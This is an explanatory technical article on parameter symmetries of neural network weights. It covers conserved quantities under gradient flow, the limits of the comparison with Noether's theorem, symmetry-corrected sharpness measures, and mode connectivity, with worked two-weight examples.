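# Symmetries of neural network weights and what they imply about training and fine-tuning

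## Networks, loss and symmetries of the weights

A parameter symmetry of a neural network is a transformation of its weights that leaves the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, unchanged. Usually it also leaves the network's output for every input unchanged. Such symmetries are common. Some only relabel parts of the network. Others change groups of weights continuously without affecting any output, and many of these have a corresponding quantity that stays constant under an idealised form of training.

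### Weights, loss and training

A neural network passes data through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, called a weight, and adds the results and a constant, called the bias. It then usually applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to the sum. Training adjusts the weights and biases, and "the weights" often means both.

The smallest useful example has two weights in a row and no activation:

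f(x) = w₁·w₂·x

This network doubles its input both when (w₁, w₂) = (2, 1) and when (w₁, w₂) = (4, 0.5). These are different points in the space of possible weights, but they give the same function.

The loss is a single number for how badly a network does on some dataset. Suppose the two-weight network ought to output 3 when x = 1. A standard choice is half the squared error, L = ½(w₁·w₂ − 3)², which equals 0.5 at both settings. The gradient ∇L collects the slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step the other way, again and again:

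θ → θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow a smooth path given by dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). In practice, training takes finite steps, but exact results are much easier to prove for the smooth path.

Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, they feed a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Fine-tuning is further training on new data; for example, a developer might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Safety fine-tuning is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave as its developer intends. One widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the outputs that people prefer and penalises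 the others.

In weight space, fine-tuning differs from pretraining in two main ways. It uses a new loss, and it starts from the weights where pretraining stopped instead of from random ones. Many other settings of the weights would have computed the same function as these pretrained weights.

### Moving the weights or moving the data

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x. An invertible transformation T of the weights preserves the function if

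f(x; T(θ)) = f(x; θ) for every input x and every setting θ.

In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) start from the looser requirement that T preserve the loss, L(T(θ)) = L(θ), and treat preserving the function as its strictest form. Any T that preserves the function also preserves the loss on every dataset.

In machine learning, the word "symmetry" more often refers to the data. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat if you rotate it or shift it a little to the left. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021), a long treatment of such symmetries, expresses this as f(ρ(g)x) = f(x), where g is the shift and ρ(g)x is the shifted picture. A parameter symmetry instead changes the weights and keeps the input fixed.

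The two kinds of symmetry also have different origins. An image of a cat still shows a cat when shifted, but this symmetry comes from the data, and a network may not respect it. Ordinary fully connected networks don't, which is one reason attempts to use them for pattern recognition in the 1970s went badly. A parameter symmetry comes from the architecture. If it preserves the function the network computes, it holds at random weights before training begins, and it would still hold if someone scrambled all the labels in the dataset.

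Symmetric data can create an extra symmetry of the weights, but this seems to be the exception. Gallev, Shahverdi and Flinth (2026), in *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks*, proved that for a class of losses that includes the logistic loss, and from almost any starting point, a finite symmetry of the data adds no new conserved quantity (a function of the weights that keeps its starting value throughout gradient flow). With squared error, such a symmetry can add one in a class of architectures that includes linear networks.

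### Discrete and continuous symmetries

Take a hidden layer, one between input and output, and swap two of its units, letting each keep all its incoming and outgoing connections. The next layer now adds up the same contributions in a different order, so the output is the same. If W₁ holds the weights into the layer, W₂ the weights out of it, and σ is the activation, then for any permutation matrix P

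(W₂P⁻¹)·σ(PW₁x) = W₂·σ(W₁x).

This reordering works for any activation, provided every unit in the layer uses the same one. A layer of d units has d! orderings (3,628,800 for ten units), and the counts for separate layers multiply, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes.

Permutations are discrete, since two units cannot be partly swapped. A permutation maps a solution to a distant point in the space of weights, but it does not provide a path along which the weights could move gradually from one to the other. The same is true of sign flips in tanh networks. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. In the early 1990s, mathematicians showed that, under certain conditions, two feedforward tanh networks compute the same function only if they differ by permutations and sign flips, which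 means that networks meeting those conditions have no continuous symmetries of their function.

A continuous symmetry comes with a dial. In the two-weight network, multiply w₁ by any positive number a and divide w₂ by it:

(w₁, w₂) → (a·w₁, w₂/a)

The product stays the same for every a. Setting a = 2 takes (2, 1) to (4, 0.5), while a = 1.001 barely changes the weights. The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that symmetries can take it to. The orbit of (2, 1) is the branch of the hyperbola w₁·w₂ = 2 on which both weights are positive, which also contains (1, 2) and (200, 0.01).

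The generator of a continuous symmetry is the direction in which the symmetry starts to move the weights. It is the derivative of the transformation with respect to the dial, taken at the position where the transformation changes nothing, here a = 1. In this example the generator is (w₁, −w₂), which is (2, −1) at the first setting and (4, −0.5) at the second. A very small step in this direction leaves the product, and hence the loss, almost unchanged. A generator therefore points along a flat direction, one along which the loss does not change.

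### Four continuous families

A network's symmetries depend on its components. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) sorted the common ones into translation, scale and rescale symmetries. Two weight matrices with no activation between them have a larger family of symmetries.

**Shifting the inputs to a softmax.** The softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities, and language models use it to choose the next piece of text. It computes pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the score of option i. Scores of 1 and 3 give the same probabilities as scores of 101 and 103, because a constant added to every score multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Each score comes from its own row of weights, zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ. One can therefore add the same vector v to every row:

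wᵢ → wᵢ + v for all i

Every score then rises by v·x, which cancels. Adding one constant to all the biases has no effect either.

**Scaling the weights before a normalisation layer.** Batch normalisation takes the values that a unit produces across a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation: BN(z) = (z − mean(z)) / √Var(z). If z = w·x + b, then for any a > 0 the change

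(w, b) → (a·w, a·b)

makes z, its mean and its standard deviation all a times larger, and a drops out. No other weight has to compensate. Layer normalisation and several relatives often have scaling symmetries of a similar form. In practice software adds a tiny constant under the square root to avoid division by zero, so the cancellation is very slightly inexact.

**Rescaling around a ReLU unit.** The ReLU activation passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For positive a it satisfies ReLU(a·z) = a·ReLU(z), so a factor applied before the unit can come out again after it:

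(w_in, b, w_out) → (a·w_in, a·b, w_out/a)

The factor a must be positive, because ReLU(3) is 3 but ReLU(−3) is 0, not −3. Informal accounts such as the blog post *Swap and Scale* mistakenly allow any non-zero a. Each hidden unit has its own factor, so a layer of d ReLU units has d continuous scaling factors in addition to its d! orderings. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) uses this count to show how much redundancy there is in the weights. If ReLU is replaced by tanh or a sigmoid, the layer loses the scaling factors but keeps the orderings.

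**Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse.** If a network multiplies by W₁ and then directly by W₂, any invertible matrix G of the right size can go in between:

W₂·W₁ = (W₂·G⁻¹)·(G·W₁)

This family is much bigger than the ReLU one. With 64 units in the middle, G has 64² = 4,096 adjustable entries, while a ReLU layer of the same width has 64 scaling factors. Because a general G mixes the units, an activation that acts on each unit separately would prevent the cancellation. Purely linear networks have the symmetry throughout. Certain pairs of matrices that are multiplied together also have it, both in attention, which transformers use to relate parts of a text to each other, and in LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs relatively little computing power.

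The network f(x) = w₁·w₂·x is the smallest member of this last family, with G reduced to a single number a. It also behaves like a ReLU unit whose activation is on. It is a convenient test case for both because its weight space is two-dimensional and can be drawn in full.

### Looser kinds of symmetry

Some transformations preserve the loss but change the function. The survey by Zhao and colleagues gives the example of a linear network f(x) = Wx whose loss depends only on the inner products between its outputs for different inputs. Rotating all the outputs together changes the function but leaves these inner products, and therefore the loss, unchanged.

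Other equivalences hold only at special weights. *Interfaces and Modules* calls these accidental, as opposed to universal. For example, when w₁ = 0 in the two-weight network, the output is zero for any w₂. The weights (0, 0) and (0, 5) therefore give the same function, although no choice of a turns one into the other.

Some symmetries hold only on particular examples. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of them for networks with one hidden layer. Given k examples and more than k hidden units, one can usually change one unit arbitrarily and adjust the outgoing weights of k others so that the outputs on those examples stay the same. The outputs on other inputs may well change. Because fine-tuning replaces the dataset, a symmetry of this kind that is exact during pretraining may no longer hold when fine-tuning starts,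 whereas a symmetry of the function still holds.

For most architectures, nobody knows whether the list of known symmetries is complete. Zhao, Walters and colleagues built a program that searches for symmetries and found some in pretrained transformers.

### Same function, different weights

Every point on an orbit computes the same function, but other quantities can differ from point to point. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) states the general principle that a quantity that changes under a function-preserving transformation is a property of the chosen weights, not of the function the network has learned.

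But networks on the same orbit can have quite different hidden-layer responses. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, compared small ReLU networks that solve XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. For each network, they tabulated how similarly the hidden layer responds to each pair of input patterns. Networks with spare units could compute exactly the same function and still have nearly uncorrelated tables.

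They can also learn differently from then on. Suppose the two-weight network starts at either (2, 1) or (4, 0.5), with the target of 3 and a learning rate of 0.01. The error is −1 in both cases, and the gradient is the error times (w₂, w₁), which is (−1, −2) for the first and (−0.5, −4) for the second. One step of gradient descent moves the weights to (2.01, 1.02) and (4.005, 0.54), so the first network now multiplies its input by 2.0502 and the second by 2.1627. The two networks started with the same function and loss and trained on the same new data, but after one step they compute different functions, and the second has moved more than three times as far towards the target.

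So a property of the weights that has no effect on a model's current behaviour can still affect what the model learns next. A model carries such properties from pretraining into fine-tuning, and continuous symmetries identify some that gradient flow would never change. If training leaves some quantities unchanged, can anyone use them to work out what fine-tuning can or cannot change in a model?

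## How a symmetry produces a conserved quantity

Every continuous symmetry restricts the directions in which gradient flow can move the weights. For many symmetries, but not all, this restriction keeps some quantity computed from the weights constant throughout training.

### From a flat direction to a constant

Let T_a be a continuous symmetry with its dial at a. The loss is the same all along an orbit, so

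L(T_a(θ)) = L(θ) for every a.

The right-hand side does not depend on a, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to a must be zero. At the dial position where T_a changes nothing, the chain rule turns this derivative into a product of two vectors:

∇L(θ) · χ(θ) = 0

Here χ(θ) is the generator at θ. The equation means that the gradient is perpendicular to the generator, just as the steepest direction up a hill is perpendicular to the contour line.

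Gradient flow moves the weights in the direction −∇L, so their velocity dθ/dt is perpendicular to the generator too. On its own, this only limits how the weights can move at each instant. It becomes a fact about the whole path if the generator happens to be the gradient of some function h of the weights, χ = ∇h. In that case

dh/dt = ∇h · dθ/dt = −χ · ∇L = 0,

and h keeps its starting value for as long as training lasts.

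If the symmetry preserves the network's function, this argument doesn't depend on the dataset. A developer could switch to new data or a new loss partway through training, as happens when fine-tuning follows pretraining, and h would still not change as long as both stages were gradient flow.

*An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (Yang and Ziyin, 2025) derives the same right angle from a more general identity, which also covers transformations that change the output predictably. For example, doubling every weight in a three-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies its output by eight. The slope of the loss along such a transformation can be nonzero, so the argument above does not give a conserved quantity.

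### The two-weight network on its hyperbola

Take f(x) = w₁·w₂·x again, with the loss L = ½(w₁·w₂ − y)² for a single example with x = 1 and target y. Write e for the error w₁·w₂ − y. The gradient is (e·w₂, e·w₁) and the generator is (w₁, −w₂), so their product is

e·w₂·w₁ − e·w₁·w₂ = 0.

The generator is the gradient of ½(w₁² − w₂²), so gradient flow conserves w₁² − w₂². We can also check this directly from the weights' equations, dw₁/dt = −e·w₂ and dw₂/dt = −e·w₁. Both w₁² and w₂² change at the rate −2e·w₁·w₂, so their difference is constant.

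If the weights start at (2, 1), the difference w₁² − w₂² is 4 − 1 = 3, so they can move only along the hyperbola w₁² − w₂² = 3. If the target is 3, they stop where this curve meets w₁·w₂ = 3, at about (2.20, 1.36). From the other start used earlier, (4, 0.5), the difference is 15.75 and the weights stop at about (4.04, 0.74). The two trained networks compute the same function and lie at different points on the same orbit.

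Training moves the weights across the symmetry's orbits. The orbit of (2, 1) is the curve w₁·w₂ = 2, and a network that moved along it would keep multiplying its input by 2 and never reduce its loss. Gradient flow leaves this curve at a right angle and crosses the orbits where w₁·w₂ is 2.1, 2.5 and so on until it reaches the one where w₁·w₂ is 3. Along the way it follows a curve of constant w₁² − w₂², and these curves form a bent grid with the orbits.

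In *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022) use the values of conserved quantities as coordinates for the many weight settings that reach the same minimum loss. This is possible because applying a symmetry to a trained network changes those values. Common ways of choosing the random starting weights confine the values to a small range, so gradient flow from such starts reaches only a small part of the minimum.

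The conserved quantity also accounts for the different learning speeds of the two starting points. Write c for the product w₁·w₂ and Q for w₁² − w₂². Under gradient flow,

dc/dt = (y − c)·(w₁² + w₂²) = (y − c)·√(Q² + 4c²).

Both networks start with c = 2, but the square root is 5 for the network with Q = 3 and 16.25 for the one with Q = 15.75. This is why the network that started at (4, 0.5) moved more than three times as far in its first step. Q thus sets how fast the output responds to new data.

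The network's function can still change while Q is conserved. Suppose the target is changed to −3 after training to 3. The weights move back along the same hyperbola, pass through (1.73, 0) and stop at about (2.20, −1.36). The network's output has changed sign for every input, but Q has stayed at 3 throughout. Ordinary gradient descent takes finite steps, so Q also drifts slightly. The single step from (2, 1) to (2.01, 1.02) in the previous section lowered it from 3 to 2.9997.

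### Sum, norm and imbalance

Kunin and colleagues derived the conserved quantities for shift, scale and rescale symmetries. In each case the generator is a gradient, so the symmetry produces a conserved quantity.

| Symmetry | Generator | Conserved quantity | Surface that holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the biases b₁, …, b_k before a softmax | (1, 1, …, 1) | b₁ + … + b_k | Flat plane |
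| Scale the weights w and bias b before a normalisation layer | (w, b) | ‖w‖² + b² | Sphere |
| Rescale the weights around a ReLU unit | (w_in, b, −w_out) | ‖w_in‖² + b² − ‖w_out‖² | Hyperbola, or its higher-dimensional version |

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries.

The softmax row can be verified from the usual loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct option. The slope of this loss with respect to each score is the probability of that option, minus 1 if the option is correct. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the slopes add up to 0. The changes to the biases therefore also add up to 0, so their sum stays constant. For the weights into the softmax, a separate sum is conserved for each input.

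Gradient flow can change the direction of the weight vector before a normalisation layer, but not its length. Around a ReLU unit, the weights can change in size, but the total squared size of the incoming weights and bias must change by the same amount as that of the outgoing weights. The difference between these two totals, called the unit's imbalance, therefore stays constant. For the two-weight network, the imbalance is w₁² − w₂².

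Two matrices in a row have a whole matrix of such quantities. Write the network as f(x) = UVᵀx, where U and V each have one column per hidden unit and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product UVᵀ. The chain rule gives

dU/dt = −GV and dV/dt = −GᵀU.

It follows that UᵀU and VᵀV both change at the rate −(UᵀGV + VᵀGᵀU). Their difference

UᵀU − VᵀV

therefore stays constant, entry by entry. Its diagonal holds the imbalance of each hidden unit. The entries off the diagonal involve pairs of units: they compare how much the outgoing weights of two units overlap with how much their incoming weights do. An activation between the matrices would generally destroy these pairwise constants, and for ReLU only the diagonal survives.

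*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) surveys the case of linear networks of any depth, where every hidden layer has its own conserved matrix. One of its examples has 11 inputs, four hidden layers of six units and 4 outputs, for a total of 198 weights. Each conserved matrix is symmetric, so it contains 6·7/2 = 21 separate numbers. The four matrices together contain 84, all fixed at the start of training.

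### More symmetries than conserved quantities

A layer of 64 units between two matrices has 4,096 symmetry directions, but the conserved matrix has only 64·65/2 = 2,080 separate entries. Almost half of the symmetries seem to have no corresponding conserved quantity.

Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, examine a small case that has this gap. Their network is f(x) = UVᵀx with U and V both 2×2, so it has eight weights and two hidden units. Inserting an invertible 2×2 matrix gives four independent symmetries:

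- rescale the weights around hidden unit 1;
- rescale the weights around hidden unit 2;
- mix the two units by a stretch along one diagonal and a matching squeeze along the other;
- mix the two units by a rotation.

The two rescalings produce the two imbalances as conserved quantities, and the stretch produces the entry of UᵀU − VᵀV that links the units. The rotation produces no new conserved quantity because its generator is not the gradient of any function.

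There is a simple test for this, which mathematicians call closedness. A generator χ is closed if, for every pair of weights θᵢ and θⱼ,

∂χᵢ/∂θⱼ = ∂χⱼ/∂θᵢ.

A smooth gradient always has equal cross-derivatives, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Conversely, a generator with equal cross-derivatives is the gradient of some function, at least near each point. The two-weight network's generator, χ = (w₁, −w₂), passes this test because both cross-derivatives are 0. The generator of rotations of the plane, (y, −x), fails because its cross-derivatives are 1 and −1. Its arrows circle the origin, so if it were the gradient of a function, that function would increase all the way round a circle and yet return to its starting value, which is impossible.

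If a generator fails the test, another one along the same direction might still pass. For example, (y, −x) fails, but dividing it by x² + y² gives a field that is closed everywhere except at the origin and is the gradient of an angle. No such rescaling works for the 2×2 network. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré proved in 2023 that its three conserved quantities are complete, meaning that any other conserved quantity is, at least locally, a function of those three.

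The rotation still restricts training, because the velocity of the weights is always perpendicular to the rotation's generator. But a restriction on velocity need not restrict where the weights can end up. For example, a car cannot move sideways, yet a driver can park it one metre to the left by going forwards and backwards with the wheels turned.

The theorem of Nguyen and Montúfar measures the gap in much the same way. Suppose a network has N weights. At a given setting, consider the gradients for all possible training examples, and let r be the number of independent directions among them. The N − r directions perpendicular to all of these are the symmetry directions. Now suppose that someone can switch between datasets along the way. Alternating between them may carry the weights in new directions that no single dataset could produce, as in the parking manoeuvre. Let r̄ be the number of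 directions after including these. Then, near any setting where both counts stay the same,

- the number of independent symmetries is N − r;
- the number of independent conserved quantities is N − r̄;
- the gap between them is r̄ − r.

The 2×2 network has N = 8, r = 4 and r̄ = 5, so it has four symmetries and three conserved quantities, a gap of one. The two-weight network has N = 2 and r = r̄ = 1, so there is no gap.

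Where there is a gap, the conserved quantities and the final function do not fully determine the final weights. In the two-weight network, which has no gap, the final function and the value of Q determine the final weights up to an overall sign. In the 2×2 network, a curve of weight settings generally shares both the final function and the three conserved values, so these do not determine where on the curve training will stop. The conserved quantities may still determine much about the final weights. Nguyen and Montúfar trained a two-layer linear network on a small regression task, multiplying its input by a constant. They found that the initial values of the conserved quantities determined the singular values of each trained weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs along its main directions.

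Conversely, every smooth conserved quantity h comes from a symmetry. Its gradient ∇h is perpendicular to the gradient of the loss for every dataset, so moving the weights along ∇h leaves the loss unchanged. This symmetry may be only partial, because the flow along ∇h can send the weights to infinity in finite time. The survey by Zhao and colleagues had left open whether all conserved quantities come from known symmetries. The symmetry constructed here need not be a known one.

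### How the general rule emerged

Researchers found particular conserved quantities well before they had a general explanation for them. In 2013, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli used a balance between layers to solve the training of deep linear networks. Du, Hu and Lee extended the idea to ReLU and similar activations in 2018. In 2020, Kunin and colleagues traced the known cases to symmetries and proposed a formula for the conserved quantity, θ · χ(θ), which works if the symmetry meets an extra condition. Głuch and Urbanke dropped the fixed formula in 2021 and looked for any function whose rate of change matched the restriction on the velocity. In 2023, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré asked how many independent conserved quantities a network has, and answered this for shallow linear and ReLU networks.

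In a toy network from Nguyen and Montúfar, the fixed formula fails to give a conserved quantity, but the closedness test leads to one. The network's output is w₁·exp(2w₂)·x. Adding g to w₂ and multiplying w₁ by exp(−2g) leaves the output unchanged, so the generator is (−2w₁, 1). The formula θ · χ gives w₂ − 2w₁², which changes during training. But the generator is closed, since both cross-derivatives are 0, and it is the gradient of w₂ − w₁², which gradient flow conserves.

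### Where the comparison with Noether's theorem fails

Papers on this subject often invoke Noether's theorem, which Emmy Noether published in 1918. It concerns physical systems whose motion follows from a Lagrangian, a function of positions and velocities. The action is the integral of the Lagrangian over time, and the system follows a path for which small changes leave the action unchanged to first order. Noether proved that every continuous symmetry of the action has a corresponding conserved quantity. For example, angular momentum is conserved if the laws of motion are the same in every orientation, and energy is conserved if they are the same at all times.

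Continuous symmetries also produce conserved quantities under gradient flow. But as Nguyen and Montúfar point out, Noether's theorem does not apply directly, because the equation dθ/dt = −∇L does not come from a Lagrangian. A planet has inertia, so a force changes its velocity, whereas under gradient flow the slope of the loss sets the velocity itself, as if the weights were sinking through thick syrup. The loss function does not depend explicitly on time, yet nothing like energy is conserved. The loss keeps falling, at the rate ‖∇L‖², until the gradient vanishes.

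The conserved quantities also differ in that momentum and angular momentum depend on velocities, whereas the sum, norm and imbalance depend only on the weights' current values.

A spinning planet keeps whatever angular momentum it started with. The 2022 paper by Zhao and colleagues shows that in linear networks, and in networks whose activation respects rotations, the corresponding angular momenta of the two layers always add up to zero. Because the total is zero from every starting point, it holds no information about how a particular network began.

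Noether's theorem applies again if the weights have some inertia, as Tanaka and Kunin showed in 2021. The equation of motion then has a Lagrangian, and the equation becomes gradient flow as the inertia goes to zero. Zhao and colleagues found that, in this limit, Noether's conservation law reduces to only the statement that the gradient is perpendicular to the generator. Noether's theorem therefore gives the first half of the derivation above, and whether a conserved quantity follows still depends on the generator.

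### Extra conserved quantities from symmetric data

All the quantities so far hold for every dataset. When the training data have a symmetry of their own, further ones can appear, although Galley and colleagues showed that this depends on the loss. Their simplest example is a linear model with three weights:

f(x) = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + w₃·x₃

Suppose that each training example appears in three versions, with its inputs in the orders (x₁, x₂, x₃), (x₃, x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₃, x₁), and always with the same label. Under squared error, gradient flow then conserves the ratio

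(w₁ − w₂) / (w₁ + w₂ − 2w₃)

wherever the denominator is not zero. From the weights (3, 1, 0), for instance, the ratio starts at 2/4 = 0.5 and stays there.

We can see why by splitting the weights into their average and their deviations from it. The deviations add up to zero, so the vector they form lies in a plane. Averaged over the three versions of each example, the squared error depends only on the average weight and the length of this vector, so rotating the vector by any angle within the plane does not change the loss. The loss therefore has a continuous symmetry, even though the data had only three discrete arrangements. Training shrinks the deviation vector straight towards zero without changing its direction. The conserved ratio expresses this direction as a number.

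The new symmetry is a rotation, and its generator fails the closedness test. When the rotation turns a single plane, dividing the generator by the squared length fixes this, and the angle is conserved. In the 2×2 network, the rotation turns several pairs of weights at once, and only a combination of their movements has to be zero.

Squared error allows a new conserved quantity because it contains only linear and quadratic terms in the model's output, and averaging over the symmetry leaves few conditions on them. The logistic loss, expanded as a power series, has infinitely many terms. These are generally enough to recover every gradient direction that averaging might have removed, so no new conserved quantity appears.

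Galley and colleagues tested the three-weight example with ordinary gradient descent. They took four random data points, added the reordered versions of each, and trained for 150 steps from six different starting points. The ratio stayed constant to nearly the precision of the computer. Without the reordered versions, it changed by several orders of magnitude more. They also tested a simplified attention layer, without a softmax, on randomly rotated inputs. According to the theory, training cannot change the subspace spanned by the columns of the layer's weight matrices. The subspace moved slightly, as expected with a finite sample of rotations, but far less than on ordinary data.

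These experiments are small and use exact symmetries, which real datasets seldom have. The theorem for the logistic loss does not directly cover the softmax loss over many options that language models use. Unlike an imbalance, a quantity of this kind is conserved because of a symmetry in the data, so gradient flow can change it if fine-tuning uses examples without that symmetry.

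## Flat directions, with and without a symmetry behind them

A flat direction is one along which the weights can move, possibly on a curved path, without changing the loss. A direction can have zero curvature at a point without being flat. For example, if the two-weight network has to output 0 for x = 1, its loss is ½(w₁·w₂)², and every second derivative of this loss is zero at (0, 0). Moving from there along either axis keeps the loss at zero, but moving diagonally to (t, t) raises it to ½t⁴.

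Flat directions come in three kinds:

- **Architectural** flat directions come from symmetries of the network's function, so they are flat for every dataset.
- **Local** flat directions exist only in part of weight space, for example where a ReLU unit never switches on. They too leave the function unchanged.
- **Data-dependent** flat directions leave the loss on the training data unchanged but alter the outputs for other inputs.

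Only along a data-dependent direction can a model's behaviour change while its training loss stays the same.

### Valleys of equally good solutions

If one weight setting minimises the loss, so does every other setting on its orbit. Suppose the two-weight network has to output 2 for x = 1. Its loss, ½(w₁·w₂ − 2)², is zero along the hyperbola w₁·w₂ = 2. The solutions therefore form two infinitely long, flat valley floors, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

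Larger networks have many flat directions, and the 2022 paper by Zhao and colleagues gives formulas for counting them. A linear network with 10 inputs, 64 hidden units and 10 outputs has 1,280 weights. At a typical setting of these weights, 1,180 independent directions lie along the orbit. The other 100 change the function, one for each entry of the 10×10 matrix that the network computes.

### Why curvature is a poor measure of a solution

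These valleys complicate the popular idea that a solution generalises better, meaning it does as well on new data as on its training data, if the loss around it is flat. The idea goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who argued in the 1990s that the weights of a flat solution need less precision, which makes the solution simpler in that sense. A common measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness, is the largest eigenvalue or the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

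For the two-weight network at zero loss, the Hessian has the rows (w₂², w₁·w₂) and (w₁·w₂, w₁²). One eigenvalue is 0, for the direction along the valley. The other is the curvature across the valley,

w₁² + w₂².

This is 5 at (2, 1), 16.25 at (4, 0.5) and about 40,000 at (200, 0.01). All three settings compute the same function, so they generalise equally well.

The same sum appeared earlier as √(Q² + 4c²), the factor that sets how fast the output c responds to new data. For a given function, the curvature depends only on the imbalance Q, which gradient flow never changes. If two such networks learn the same function, any difference in their curvature therefore comes from their starting weights.

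*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) turned this observation into a general objection. If we multiply one layer of a ReLU network by a and divide the next by a, the second derivatives with respect to the first layer's weights are divided by a², and those with respect to the second layer's weights are multiplied by a². For instance, moving from (2, 1) to (4, 0.5) changes the diagonal of the Hessian from (1, 4) to (0.25, 16). A suitable choice of a can therefore make the largest curvature arbitrarily large at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian.

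Other definitions of flatness also fail. One measures the volume of the connected region where the loss stays close to its minimum. In a ReLU network this region has infinite volume, so every minimum counts as infinitely flat. Another takes the highest loss within a fixed distance of the solution. Shrinking the first layer and scaling up the next to compensate can bring the solution within that distance of a point where the first layer's weights are all zero and the network gives the same output for every input.

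Dinh and colleagues showed that these numbers are not properties of the function. Their result does not rule out the link between flatness and generalisation that earlier experiments had suggested for solutions found by ordinary training.

Symmetries other than rescaling cause the same problem. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) examines a flatness-based bound for certifying a classifier's robustness. The shift symmetry of the softmax can send this bound to infinity without changing any probability. Multiplying the bound by a correction factor does not generally help. The paper instead uses the smallest value the bound takes on the orbit.

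### Sharpness corrected for symmetry

A better measure would give every point on an orbit the same value. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues proposed in 2021, does this for rescaling by measuring each weight change relative to the weight's size. Raising both weights of the two-weight network by 1% raises its output by about 2%, whether the weights start at (2, 1) or (4, 0.5).

Adaptive sharpness does not account for the invertible-matrix symmetry of attention layers. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) calculate that this symmetry makes half the weights of a standard single-head attention layer redundant. They propose geodesic sharpness, which treats each orbit as a single point. It considers only changes that lead off the orbit, and measures their size independently of the starting point within the orbit. It follows geodesics, the counterparts of straight lines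 in the curved space of orbits. For attention layers, the researchers had to approximate these paths.

They then tested whether the measure tracks the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on test data and on training data. The table gives the rank correlation between sharpness and this gap. A value of 1 would mean that sharper models always have larger gaps, and −1 that they always have smaller ones. Geodesic sharpness has two values because they tried two ways of measuring distance.

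| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 small linear networks, synthetic data | −0.68 | −0.83 and −0.86 |
| 72 image classifiers, fine-tuned from the model CLIP | −0.41 | −0.71 and −0.70 |
| 35 language models, fine-tuned from the model BERT | 0.06 | 0.28 and 0.38 |

Correcting for symmetry strengthened the correlation in every group, but its sign differed between groups. Flatter language models generalised better, as the original idea predicts, while among the image classifiers and the small linear networks the sharpest models did best. Da Silva and colleagues could not explain the reversal, and they accept that it limits the measure's use for prediction.

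Later work has not restored the simple version of the idea either. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) calls invariance under rescaling necessary but not sufficient, because the many invariant measures differ in how well they track generalisation. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats this invariance as merely desirable, partly because rescaling is only one way to change the weights without changing the function. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) found a strong negative correlation between ordinary sharpness and the gap in loss in GPT-2 models trained with AdamW, a common optimiser that includes weight decay. The choice of measure also matters for theories that use curvature to explain how fine-tuning erodes safety training.

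### Paths between minima

In 2018, two research groups found that separately trained networks could often be joined by a curve along which the loss hardly changes. This is called mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a minimum that training reaches. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025), Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues worked out how far symmetry can explain it.

If two minima lie on the same connected part of an orbit, a symmetry supplies the path. From (2, 1) to (4, 0.5) one can follow

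(2·2ᵗ, 2⁻ᵗ), with t going from 0 to 1,

and the output stays at 2 the whole way. A straight line does not have this property. Halfway along it, at (3, 0.75), the output is 2.25, which is a small error. Halfway between (200, 0.01) and (0.01, 200), however, both weights are about 100 and the output is about 10,000. Zhao and colleagues proved that the loss on a straight line between two minima can be arbitrarily high in a broad class of networks with a rescaling symmetry between the last two layers. Such cases need very large weights. For minima that differ only by a rescaling, any limit on the size of the weights also limits the loss on the line between them.

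Some minima are not connected by any path of minima. In the two-weight network, a path from (2, 1) to (−2, −1) has to cross w₁ = 0, where the output is 0. Minima are also disconnected in a linear network with l square weight matrices if fitting the data requires all of them to be invertible. The set of minima then consists of 2^(l−1) separate pieces, however wide the layers are, because an invertible matrix with a positive determinant cannot change continuously into one with a negative determinant without passing through a matrix that is not invertible.

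Reordering the hidden units can avoid this obstacle. Swapping two units reverses the sign of a determinant, so in networks with at least two units per hidden layer, a suitable reordering puts any two minima on the same piece. Researchers have also found that matching the units of two networks makes them easier to connect in practice.

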